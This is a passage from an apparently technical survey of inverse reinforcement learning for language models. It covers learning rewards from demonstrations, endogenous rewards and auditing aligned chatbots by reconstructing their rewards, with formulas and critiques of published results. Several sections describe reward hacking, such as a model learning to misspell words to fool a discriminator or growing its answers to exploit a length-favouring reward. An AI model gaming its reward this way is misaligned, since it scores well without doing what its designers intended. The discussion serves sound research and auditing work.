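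Gao and colleagues still compute a token's score as a log-ratio and change only the training. That training needs answers that can be marked right or wrong. The scores also depend on which model continues the text, because a weak model may fail to complete a beginning that a strong one could, so Gao and colleagues keep updating the reward model as the policy improves. Prefix training helps a developer building a reward model more than an auditor studying somebody else's finished model, because it produces a new model with better token scores and leaves the old model's log-ratios unchanged.

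## Learning a reward from human demonstrations to train a language model

Researchers also apply IRL to text that people wrote, then train a language model on the reward they recover. The usual alternative is imitation, as in *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), where developers adjust the model to give a higher probability to each next token in example answers, called demonstrations. Pre-training does the same with web text, which is less carefully chosen.

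### Why not just imitate?

A language model trained by imitation learns to predict the next token of answers that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. One odd word can leave it continuing text unlike anything it was trained on, where further mistakes are more likely. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of going off track at each token and never recovers. On average, about 5 tokens of a 100-token answer will be off track, but about 370 tokens of a 1,000-token answer. As long as mistakes are rare over the whole answer, the number of off-track tokens grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. IRL is meant to reduce this problem by scoring each token partly by what it leads to.

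The other reason to learn a reward is that it can score answers nobody has seen before. Sun and van der Schaar point out in their 2025 survey that a developer with a reward model can filter out poor answers, or generate several and keep the best, without changing the language model. A model trained to imitate demonstrations also assigns every answer a probability, but researchers disagree about how good a score that is.

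### Comparing demonstrations with the model's own answers

Demonstrations don't come with worse answers for comparison, so many methods use the model's own answers. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) look for the reward whose optimal policy, under a KL penalty, makes the demonstrations most probable. Each round of their algorithm adjusts the reward to score human answers higher and the model's answers to the same prompts lower, then trains the model on the new reward.

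They illustrate the difference from imitation with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference policy makes all three equally likely, and the demonstrations contain only one of them. Imitation gives that answer a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, their method gives it a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(e^{R/\beta}+2)$, which is 91% when $R$ is three times $\beta$. The other two answers keep about 4.5% each, which is useful if they are good answers the demonstrators happened not to write.

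As the cap $R$ on the reward grows, the probability approaches 1. Without a cap, the method has the same optimum as imitation, because every policy is optimal for some reward. Any improvement over imitation therefore has to come from limits on the reward, the way a neural network generalises, or practice on the model's own answers.

In their experiments, the gains were modest. A model's average score on a public leaderboard rose from 59.47% with SFT to 61.03% with one of their methods. They also trained models on only the preferred answers from a preference dataset, then compared the probabilities the models gave to preferred and rejected answers to new prompts. Models trained with SFT gave the rejected answers more probability, while those trained with their methods gave more to the preferred answers.

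Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) use the same objective in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*. They use refusals written by a language model to learn a separate reward for each of seven kinds of harmful request. These rewards describe how that model refuses, which may differ from how a person would.

Another approach trains a classifier, called a *discriminator*, to tell demonstrations from the model's answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) explain in *Inverse-RLignment* why this gives a reward. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, the best possible one gives an answer $y$ a probability of being a demonstration of

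$$D(y|x) = \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y|x)}{p_{\text{demo}}(y|x) + \pi(y|x)},$$

where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrators' own distribution over answers. It follows that

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = \log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}.$$

Nobody knows $p_{\text{demo}}$, but the discriminator estimates its ratio to $\pi$. Training the model to raise the log of this ratio minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{demo}})$, whereas imitation minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Imitation mainly penalises a model for giving too little probability to answers the demonstrators wrote, so a model that can't copy every style tends to spread its probability across all of them. Training against the discriminator mainly penalises answers the demonstrators would not have written, which tends to produce a model that covers fewer styles but does them well.

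A discriminator can succeed by detecting who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. It might learn, for example, that people make more spelling mistakes. A model trained on that reward would learn to misspell words, which is *reward hacking*, or scoring well in ways the designers did not want. To avoid this, Sun and van der Schaar first fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations, then trained the discriminator to separate its answers from the original model's, so that both sets came from language models. But the best possible discriminator then estimates the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer, which anyone with their weights can compute directly. The reward therefore describes what fine-tuning changed, and it describes the human writers only as well as the fine-tuned model copies them.

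### A reward with eight features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, limit the discriminator to eight numbers describing each answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the mix of topics, and the length. In their method, PARED, the discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so anyone can read its weights. The reward is $\log D$, and they refit the discriminator as the model changes.

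The demonstrations came from AI models, despite the title. In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 answered prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, with some answers aimed at adults and others at children. Wiliński and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained model's answers to new prompts with those of the original model. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties.

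| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | not reported |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the two quality scores | 73.8% | not reported |

PARED did best as a second stage after SFT, although its 95% confidence interval with 4,000 demonstrations (83.0% to 88.2%) overlaps with DPO's (78.9% to 84.7%). The method in the last row uses the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores but ignores the demonstrations after SFT. It did worse than SFT alone, which suggests that it is better to match the demonstrations' balance of features than to push both scores as high as possible. But with another model, Gemma 3 4B, reinforcement learning on the two scores did better than PARED, winning 75.9% of comparisons to PARED's 61.8%.

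Wiliński and colleagues also trained the model without refitting the discriminator. The frozen discriminator had positive weights on length, and the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the discriminator ranked the model's answers above real demonstrations about 92% of the time, but the win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting kept the average length near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate in the table. Leaving length out of the features worked nearly as well, giving win rates of 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting.

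The positive weights on length mean that, with the other features equal, a longer answer was more likely to be a demonstration than one of the samples used for comparison. They don't show that the demonstrators valued long answers. A discriminator's reward describes a difference between two sets of text, so it changes as the model learns. If the model matched the demonstrations perfectly, the reward would be the same for every answer. PARED's refitted reward is therefore useful for training but a poor record of what the demonstrators wanted.

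### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward readable in a different way, by writing it as code. A language model uses some expert runs to write several candidate rewards as Python programs. Each program gets a fitness score for how well it separates the expert's states from other states. The language model revises the fitter programs after seeing examples they scored incorrectly, and the best versions go on to the next round. An agent trains on the best program, and the agent's runs are added to the non-expert examples, which helps expose loopholes in the reward.

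GRACE was tested on simulated robots, mazes and Android phone tasks, but not on text generated by a language model. On four robot tasks, agents trained on reward programs written by GPT-4o earned between 77% and 97% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. Finding each program took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

A reward written as readable code is easier to check than a neural network, but it is equally ambiguous evidence of the expert's motives. If an agent learns poorly from a reward program, Sapora and colleagues tell the language model to rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily during an expert's run. The rewards for individual steps may then reflect this instruction rather than anything the expert cared about.

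### Next-token training with an extra term

Sampling answers during training is slow, and training a discriminator and a model against each other can be unstable. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from *inverse soft-Q-learning*, which learns a soft Q-function from demonstrations and then calculates the reward from it. They show that a version of this method amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over the tokens of the demonstrations:

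$$-\log\pi(a|s) + \lambda\big(\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,v(s')\big)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain imitation. The soft value $v(s)$ is the log of the sum of the exponentials of the model's *logits*, the raw scores it gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

The expression in brackets is the reward that the model implies for the token, given by the formula for rewards that fit a policy. The added term, called a *temporal-difference* term because it compares values at successive steps, keeps these rewards close to zero on the demonstrations. For example, without discounting, if a token has a probability of 0.5 and the soft value falls from 2 to 1 when the model adds it, the implied reward is $-0.69 + 2 - 1 = 0.31$.

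Plain imitation does not constrain these values. Adding 10 to every logit at one point in the text raises $v$ there by 10 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the next-token loss stays the same. The extra loss term links the logits at each step to those at the next, so later parts of an answer can influence how the model learns the earlier ones.

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model on tasks such as summarisation, maths problems and translation. The extra term improved performance slightly and made the T5 models' outputs noticeably more varied. The performance gains were larger with small datasets and long answers, as expected from the argument about accumulating mistakes. An update took 196 milliseconds on the smallest T5 model, compared with 189 for plain imitation, and 1,355 milliseconds on the largest, compared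 with 1,031.

They also tried adding the model's own samples to the training data, which made the outputs more varied but barely improved accuracy. Their explanation is that a model writing a single answer can't take back a wrong word, whereas a driver who drifts out of lane can steer back, so the model has less to gain from practising recovery.

The samples did improve the reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues ranked answers using the rewards from a version in which samples made up 10% of the data, and compared the ranking with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries on one common measure, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths. Rewards from models trained by plain imitation had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Part of this difference may come from ranking answers to different prompts together, because plain imitation leaves an arbitrary constant in the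 reward for each prompt. These constants could hide a real correlation among answers to the same prompt.

### The reward behind plain imitation

If imitation is IRL with $\lambda = 0$, then a model trained only to imitate should also have a reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Beyond Imitation*, where they prove that SFT is a special case of inverse soft-Q-learning. They assume no discounting and no penalty on the size of the reward, and they use the fact that adding a token to a text has only one possible result. For a demonstration of $H$ tokens, inverse soft-Q-learning then maximises

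$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0).$$

Each term in the sum is the reward that $Q$ implies for a token. The last term subtracts the soft value of the prompt, so the objective favours rewards that make the demonstration look good compared with what the soft-optimal policy would achieve. The value at the end of the answer is zero. The subtracted values are therefore $V(s_0), V(s_1), \dots, V(s_{H-1})$, and pairing each with the Q-value from the same step gives

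$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log\pi(a_t|s_t).$$

This is the log-probability of the demonstration (at a temperature of 1), which is what SFT maximises.

The equivalence holds for any text, including random characters, because finding the reward whose soft-optimal policy best predicts a text is the same as finding the policy that best predicts it. The reward it gives an imitating model therefore only rationalises the model's behaviour.

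Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in a recovered reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. The proof requires a penalty on large rewards, but the equivalence with SFT assumes there is no such penalty, so the proof doesn't cover a reward calculated from an ordinary SFT model.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim in *Generalist Reward Models*, which is that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a good general-purpose reward model. They treat the logits as a soft Q-function and define the *endogenous reward* of a token as

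$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

Over a complete answer, all the values cancel except the one at the prompt, leaving $\alpha\log\pi(y|x) + V(x)$. The more probable of two answers to the same prompt therefore always has the higher endogenous reward. Apart from potential shaping, the endogenous reward is the log-probability reward that makes every model optimal.

The shaping is arbitrary too, because next-token training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits at each step. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims to remove this ambiguity, on the grounds that the endogenous reward is the smallest one that fits the data under maximum entropy. Preferring small rewards can narrow the choice, as it did for Ng and Russell, but it isn't evidence that the people who wrote the text had that reward.

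### Were the writers experts?

Li, Xu and colleagues connect the endogenous reward to a true reward by assuming that the training text came from an expert whose policy was soft-optimal for the true reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists near-optimal demonstrations among the conditions for the result. The assumption is reasonable for carefully chosen example answers but much less so for web text. If 60% of writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" and 40% with "Canberra", a model that imitates them perfectly gives "Sydney" the higher endogenous reward. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that answers common in the training data receive higher rewards.

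Even with a perfect expert, their guarantee is weak for long answers. They prove that the predicted preferences between two answers differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the answer's length and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token. With $\alpha = 1$, 500 tokens and an error of only 0.01, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because their measure of difference can't exceed 1.

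Their experiments are more persuasive. On RM-Bench, which tests choosing the better of two answers to a prompt, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best method of prompting the same Qwen model to judge the answers scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward did well on chat (84.7%) but poorly on maths (56.7%) and code (53.2%). On the hardest pairs, it was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

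This is consistent with the near-zero correlations that Wulfmeier and colleagues found, because the arbitrary constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a poor test of what a model can learn from human text alone, since its developers had also trained it on preferences.

The endogenous reward also changes with the instructions. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model four sets of instructions, for academic, business, literary and entertainment answers. Each version was most accurate in its own field. The literary version chose the preferred answer 63% of the time on literature and art, but only 32% to 36% elsewhere. A claim about the reward inside a language model must therefore specify both the model and its instructions.

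### Why it favours obvious text

Without an entropy bonus, the policy that maximises such a reward always gives the most probable answer, so the model in the earlier example would output "Sydney" every time.

A KL penalty towards the original model reduces this effect but does not remove it. If $\alpha = 1$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the log-ratio formula makes the new policy proportional to $\pi(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}$. Li, Xu and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in a maths experiment. At the optimum, that would raise every probability to the 101st power before rescaling, which would make "Sydney" practically certain. Training may stop well short of the optimum, but it still moves the policy towards it.

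Such training can still help if the most probable answer is usually right. In the maths experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Li, Xu and colleagues also prove that the trained model's shortfall from the expert grows at most in proportion to the answer's length, while their bound for imitation grows with the square of the length. This is a theoretical reason to expect improvement, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a better model, and the theorem assumes a near-optimal expert. They also warn that the method could amplify a model's existing biases.

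Good writing often depends on less predictable choices. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, call the pull towards stock phrases *triviality bias*. They asked three leading language models to pick the best sentences from 10,000 pieces of writing. These sentences had an average endogenous reward of −1.11, slightly below the −1.08 for ordinary sentences.

Their correction compares a model $\pi_s$, fine-tuned on good writing, with the same model before fine-tuning, $\pi_b$. The reward for a token becomes

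$$\log\pi_s(a|s) + k\,\big(1-\pi_s(a|s)\big)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)},$$

where $k$ and $\lambda$ are positive settings (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the earlier one). The added term rewards tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and it shrinks to nothing for tokens that are almost certain anyway.

Suppose $k = \lambda = 1$. A predictable word with a probability of 0.9 in both models has a reward of −0.11, with or without the correction. A rarer word whose probability rose from 0.005 to 0.05 has an uncorrected reward of −3.00 and a corrected one of −0.81. The predictable word still has the higher reward, but the correction reduces the gap from 2.89 to 0.70.

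Wang and colleagues then trained fine-tuned models on the corrected and uncorrected rewards. The table shows some of their results; higher scores are better.

| Test | SFT only | Endogenous reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Literature and arts, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Maths average, Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
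| Maths average, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 31.9 | 33.6 |

The uncorrected reward still improved on SFT in all four rows, so triviality bias limits the benefit but does not always cancel it. The writing scores come from language models acting as judges, which may have their own biases. Using the correction without the log-probability lowered the long-form writing score to 76.2, well below SFT.

Raw log-probability did worse as a reward for Li, Vu and colleagues, who summed it over the whole answer instead of averaging it over the tokens as Wang and colleagues did. A log-probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, and the model learns to stop early. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o on three sets of instructions, their four trained models won only 40% to 51% of the time against the SFT models they started from.

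Subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT raised the win rates to between 55% and 67%. The reward becomes a log-ratio between two models. This ratio can be positive or negative, so it no longer favours short answers by default. It reflects only what changed in the second half of SFT, so training on it pushes the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it.

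## Fitting a reward to the outputs of an aligned language model

Computing a log-ratio requires probabilities from both models, and companies that sell access to a chatbot don't have to reveal its probabilities. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers has to learn the reward from samples. The auditor gives the same prompts to the trained model and the reference, then trains a separate network to score the trained model's answers higher than the reference's. This network is the recovered reward. The auditor can inspect it by examining its weights or by editing an answer and seeing how the score changes.

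Some auditors may prefer this approach even when they have the probabilities. A log-ratio comes from two large networks that are hard to interpret, whereas the auditor chooses the separate network's inputs and can keep it simple enough to analyse.

### Recovering a toxicity score

Joselowitz and colleagues tested the approach on Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained a toxicity classifier, used RLHF to make the models write text that it scored as less toxic, and tried to recover its scores from the models' outputs. The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's internal representation of a text, plus a constant, $\hat R(o) = w\cdot h(o) + b$. For each prompt, the method compares a non-toxic output $o^+$ from the trained model with a toxic output $o^-$ from the reference model. With $x = \hat R(o^+) - \hat R(o^-)$, the loss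 for the pair is $-x$ when the non-toxic output has the higher score and $-2x$ when the toxic one does.

Ranking a pair correctly with a reward gap of 0.5 gives a loss of −0.5, while ranking it incorrectly with the same gap gives a loss of 1, so mistakes count double. The loss contains no fixed margin, although Joselowitz and colleagues call this a maximum-margin method in the tradition of Abbeel and Ng. If a reward ranks every pair correctly, multiplying it by ten makes the loss ten times as negative, so the scale of the learned reward depends on a limit on the weights or on when training stops.

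The main test of the recovered rewards was how well they classified comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The accuracy was 84% for the 70M model and 89% for the 410M model, slightly better than the training reward. An appendix breaks the results down by class and includes models whose RLHF had barely reduced toxicity.

| Model | RLHF | Non-toxic comments classified correctly | Toxic comments classified correctly |
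|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Successful | 99.2% | 50.0% |
| 410M | Successful | 74.0% | 95.2% |
| 70M | Poor | 100% | 0% |
| 410M | Poor | 97.6% | 18.4% |

If the test set has equal numbers of each class, as the training set did, the overall accuracies after successful RLHF are about 75% and 85%, below the headline figures. After poor RLHF they are 50% and 58%.

The result should be near 50% after poor RLHF, because when training barely changes a model, its log-ratios are close to zero and there is almost no reward to find. But the recovered rewards did not reveal this. On a set of polite and abusive example comments, the 70M model's reward scored every comment between 422 and 429, and the 410M model's scored every one at about 193. After successful RLHF, scores on the same comments stayed between about -41 and 41. An auditor who took large scores as a sign of strong incentives would therefore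 have mistaken the two useless rewards for the strongest ones.

The same comments show where the better recovered rewards differ from the training reward. Rewording a polite comment about deleting an article raised the training reward only from 5.21 to 5.28, but it cut the 410M model's recovered reward from 18.28 to 7.75. Removing an insult from another comment raised the training reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but it raised the 70M model's recovered reward only from 1.37 to 1.39, so that reward was apparently insensitive to the insult.

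Refitting the reward can also produce a different result. In an earlier version of the paper, accuracy across repeated runs with identical settings ranged from below 30% to above 80% for the 70M model, and from about 30% to 70% for the 410M model. Joselowitz and colleagues found their best rewards only after many attempts and saw no pattern that would have identified them in advance. They could choose by accuracy because they had labelled comments. An auditor without labels would have to choose by how well each reward separates the two models' outputs. That may not be enough to pick one, because Joselowitz and colleagues also present eight different rewards that fit equally well.

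They then used the recovered rewards to train new models. In the earlier version of the paper, the new 70M model was less toxic than the one trained on the original reward, with a toxicity probability of 3.49% on a public set of provocative prompts. The new 410M model was slightly more toxic than its original, which had a toxicity probability of 23.49%, but less toxic than a model without RLHF. The 70M model's improvement is useful for reducing toxicity, but it suggests that the recovered reward differs from the original, unless the improvement is only variation between training runs.

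### Do the labels supply the signal?

Accuracy on human labels doesn't measure how well the method recovered the training reward. After successful RLHF, the 410M model's recovered reward agreed with the training reward on only 72.0% of test comments. The recovered reward was right and the training reward wrong on 14.6%, and the reverse was true on 13.4%. A noisy copy of the training reward would be wrong in most of these disagreements, so the recovered reward must contain information about toxicity from another source. Possible sources include the labels and the language model's representation $h$, since a network learns a good deal about insults from pre-training on web text.

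The method uses labels when it pairs outputs, taking non-toxic ones from one side and toxic ones from the other. In the main experiments, the training pool had 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw, a public collection of human-labelled online comments.

A smaller demonstration by Joselowitz and colleagues shows that this sorting can hide an effect of RLHF. A model completed short sentences with an adjective. Its RLHF reward was about 0.5 for a word on a non-toxic list, about −0.5 for a word on a toxic list and 0 for any other word. Before RLHF, 500 completions contained 217 non-toxic words, 151 toxic words and 132 others, mostly made-up words. Afterwards there were 499 non-toxic words, no toxic ones and one other. RLHF had almost eliminated made-up words, as expected from a reward that scored them below non-toxic words. But the recovered reward came from comparing non-toxic outputs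 after RLHF with toxic outputs before it, so the data contained no evidence about made-up words.

Sorting can also create a false preference. The three completions from earlier, A, B and C, had reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and trained probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose that only B is rude. Training favoured A over B very slightly, with log-ratios of −0.18 and −0.41. But if the auditor keeps only polite outputs from the trained model and only rude ones from the reference, A wins every comparison with B, and would do so even if the two models were identical.

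The trained model does matter in these experiments, since poor RLHF ruined the result. An auditor could measure how much by drawing both sides of every pair from the reference model, sorting them by toxicity and fitting the reward again. Any remaining accuracy would come from the labels and the representation.

### Extra weight for misjudged pairs

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used RLHF with a public toxicity classifier to detoxify several language models of up to 410 million parameters, then collected 20,000 pairs of outputs for each. They counted the trained model's output as the preferred one in every pair, rather than sorting the outputs by toxicity.

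Their method, *failure-aware IRL*, concentrates on pairs that the current reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. They call these pairs failures, and argue that they are more informative than easy pairs. For a gap $\Delta$ between the preferred output's score and the other's, the method starts from one of two standard losses:

$$\max(0,\, M - \Delta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta/\tau}\big).$$

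The max-margin loss is zero once the reward gap reaches a margin $M$, while the maximum-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Failures get a larger margin, a lower temperature $\tau$ or a larger weight. A second set of reward weights, trained only on failures, corrects the reward. One version finds failures from the size of the gap alone, and another also uses toxicity labels to find outputs that the reward misclassifies.

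The table shows results for Pythia-410M. F1 measures how well each reward classifies outputs, with a maximum of 1. The last column gives each reward's distance from the training reward after removing differences in scale and zero point, so lower is better.

| Method | F1 | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin, failures found with labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
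| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Max-margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' figures, the version without labels has the best F1 scores but the largest distances from the training reward, although they write that it comes closest. Focusing on failures brought the fitted reward closer to the training reward only when labels helped to find the failures, and labels aren't part of the model's behaviour.

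The classification gain also appeared on new data. On 10,000 Jigsaw comments, the maximum-entropy version without labels was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for ordinary maximum entropy. The gain was large for insults, where only the version without labels was right on 403 comments and only the ordinary method was right on 155. It was slight for threats, where the figures were 31 and 24. Patel and colleagues also retrained SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, which then produced toxic text about 6% of the time with a failure-aware reward, 9% with an ordinary recovered reward and 4% with the training reward.

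The method is useful for detoxifying a model, but emphasising failures can distort a reconstruction of the reward, because the trained model's output isn't always the better one. In the three-completion example, the trained model gives C and the reference gives A in $0.3 \times 0.6 = 18\%$ of pairs, while the trained model gives A and the reference gives C in $0.5 \times 0.1 = 5\%$. The correct reward ranks C above A, so it scores the reference's output higher in that 5% of pairs, and the method counts them as failures.

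Those pairs are still evidence, because the ratio of 18 to 5 shows how far C is ahead. The difference between the two implicit rewards is exactly $\log(18/5)$, or about 1.28. If the misjudged pairs count 3.6 times as much as the others, the two groups balance and C's lead disappears. Patel and colleagues start the extra weight at 10, though they reduce it during training.

### Why fewer candidates may not be better ones

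For rewards of the form $\theta\cdot h(o)$, Patel and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they present as a guarantee that failures reduce the ambiguity of the reward. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two outputs' representations for pair $i$. The ordinary method accepts any $\theta$ with $\theta\cdot d_i \ge M$ for every pair. Failure-aware IRL requires $\theta\cdot d_i \ge M_{\text{fail}}$ for the failures, where $M_{\text{fail}} > M$. Any $\theta$ that meets the stricter requirement also meets the looser one, so the set of acceptable rewards can only shrink.

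The proof is correct, but the theorem excludes less than it seems to, because the failures remove only the smaller versions of each reward. Suppose $M = 1$ and $M_{\text{fail}} = 2$. Doubling any reward that the ordinary method accepts also doubles its gaps, so the doubled reward meets the stricter requirement. Every ranking of outputs that was possible before is therefore still possible. Since the scale of a recovered reward is arbitrary, excluding the smaller versions does not resolve any ambiguity that matters.

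A smaller set can also be further from the truth. Suppose an unknown weight lies between 0 and 10, and its true value is 2. A new constraint that the weight must be at least 6 shrinks the range's width from 10 to 4, but every remaining candidate is at least 4 away from the true value. The corollary in the paper's main text lists distance to the true reward among the quantities that cannot increase. The more careful version in the appendix covers only measures such as the set's width or volume.

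Adding a constraint is safe when the true reward satisfies it, which is most doubtful for the failure pairs. If A beats C in some pairs and C beats A in others, no reward can satisfy all the constraints. The experiments also used a small neural network instead of the linear reward in the theorem. The support for the method therefore comes from its results, which are good for classification and retraining but mixed for reconstruction.

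### Picking out the trained model's answer

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains the reward model to pick out the trained model's answer to each prompt from a set that also contains $K$ answers from the reference model. This avoids computing the normalising constant $Z(x)$ in the log-ratio formula.

Call the candidates $y_0, \dots, y_K$. Before reading them, each is equally likely to be the trained model's. If it is $y_i$, the probability of drawing this set of candidates is

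$$\pi(y_i|x)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x) \;=\; \frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)}\;\prod_{j=0}^{K}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x).$$

The product on the right runs over all the candidates, so it is the same for every $i$ and cancels when we compare them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_i$ is the trained model's answer is therefore its ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ divided by the sum of all the candidates' ratios. According to the log-ratio formula, each ratio equals $\exp(r(x,y_i)/\beta)/Z(x)$. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels too:

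$$P(i) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(r(x,y_j)/\beta\big)}.$$

For example, if the candidates are A, B and C, their ratios are about 0.83, 0.67 and 3, so C came from the trained model with probability $3/4.5 \approx 67\%$. Beigi and colleagues replace $r/\beta$ with a score $\hat R$ output by a network, which they train to make the right answers as probable as possible. With $K = 1$, their loss is the maximum-entropy loss that Patel and colleagues start from, at a temperature of 1.

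The cancellation makes the fit practical, but Beigi and colleagues prove that each prompt's constant remains unknown. The reward's scale is also unknown, because the data determine only $r/\beta$. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough network, the method would recover the log-ratio plus that constant.

They tested it by aligning Llama-2-7B with five existing reward models, one at a time, and trying to reconstruct each from the model's outputs. The rank correlations between the reconstructed and original rewards were 0.81, 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.89. (0.89 is the maximum, though the introduction gives it as the minimum.) The two rewards ranked pairs of answers the same way 84% to 88% of the time. If the correlations pool answers to different prompts, part of the agreement must come from how the network generalises, since the samples contain no information about how one prompt's rewards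 compare with another's.

Beigi and colleagues particularly emphasise the highest-scoring answers, where reward hacking is most likely. The two rewards' top tenths had between 89% and 93% of their answers in common. This is surprisingly high, because the overlap would be about 70% for two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9. The rewards would have to agree much more closely on the best answers than on the rest.

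### How close is the retrained model?

Beigi and colleagues then trained the reference model on the reconstructed reward, using the same settings as the original training. They compared the result with two simpler ways of copying the trained model. Imitation fine-tunes the reference model on the trained model's answers, and DPO treats those answers as preferred to the reference model's own.

| Model | KL divergence from the trained model | Average training reward | Win rate against the trained model |
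|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, untrained | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| The trained model itself | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

They describe KL divergences of this size as minimal and the reconstructed reward as functionally equivalent to the original, but the untrained reference was only 0.0458 away to begin with. Retraining closed 94% of the gap in reward but only 48% of the gap in KL divergence. The new model scores almost as well on the training reward while writing noticeably different answers. Abbeel and Ng's argument allows for this outcome even when the recovered reward is wrong.

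The divergences are also presumably averages per token, since they can't be totals for whole answers. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a KL divergence of 0.0458 assign any event probabilities that differ by at most $\sqrt{0.0458/2} \approx 0.15$. If that divergence were for whole answers, the reference would have won at least 35% of comparisons with the trained model, but it won 18.2%. Over an answer of 200 tokens, 0.024 per token adds up to 4.8, so a typical answer from the retrained model is over 100 times as likely under that model as under the original.

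In theory, training to the optimum on a correct reward would reduce the divergence to zero. The remaining divergence could come from errors in the reward, unfinished training, or the reward's scale. The network learns $r/\beta$, so the penalty weight for retraining should be 1. Suppose the original training used $\beta = 0.1$, so that a reward difference of 1 between two answers multiplied the odds of the better one by $e^{10}$. The reconstructed difference is then 10, and retraining on it with $\beta = 0.1$ instead of 1 would multiply the odds by $e^{100}$.

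Their experiments with less data show that a fairly high correlation does not guarantee a usable reward. With 5,000 pairs instead of 50,000, the reward still had a rank correlation of 0.79 and ordered 80% of answer pairs correctly. But training the reference model on this reward left it further from the trained model than when it started, with a KL divergence of 0.058.

DPO did better on all three measures, which Beigi and colleagues say is expected because it optimises the policy directly. DPO is the better choice for someone who only wants a copy of the trained model. The reason to fit a separate reward is to examine that reward.

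### Splitting the reward into features

The last layer of the reward network is linear, so the score is $w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer. Beigi and colleagues take $h$ apart with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild $h$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary, each with its own strength $f_i$. Multiplying this sum by $w$ gives

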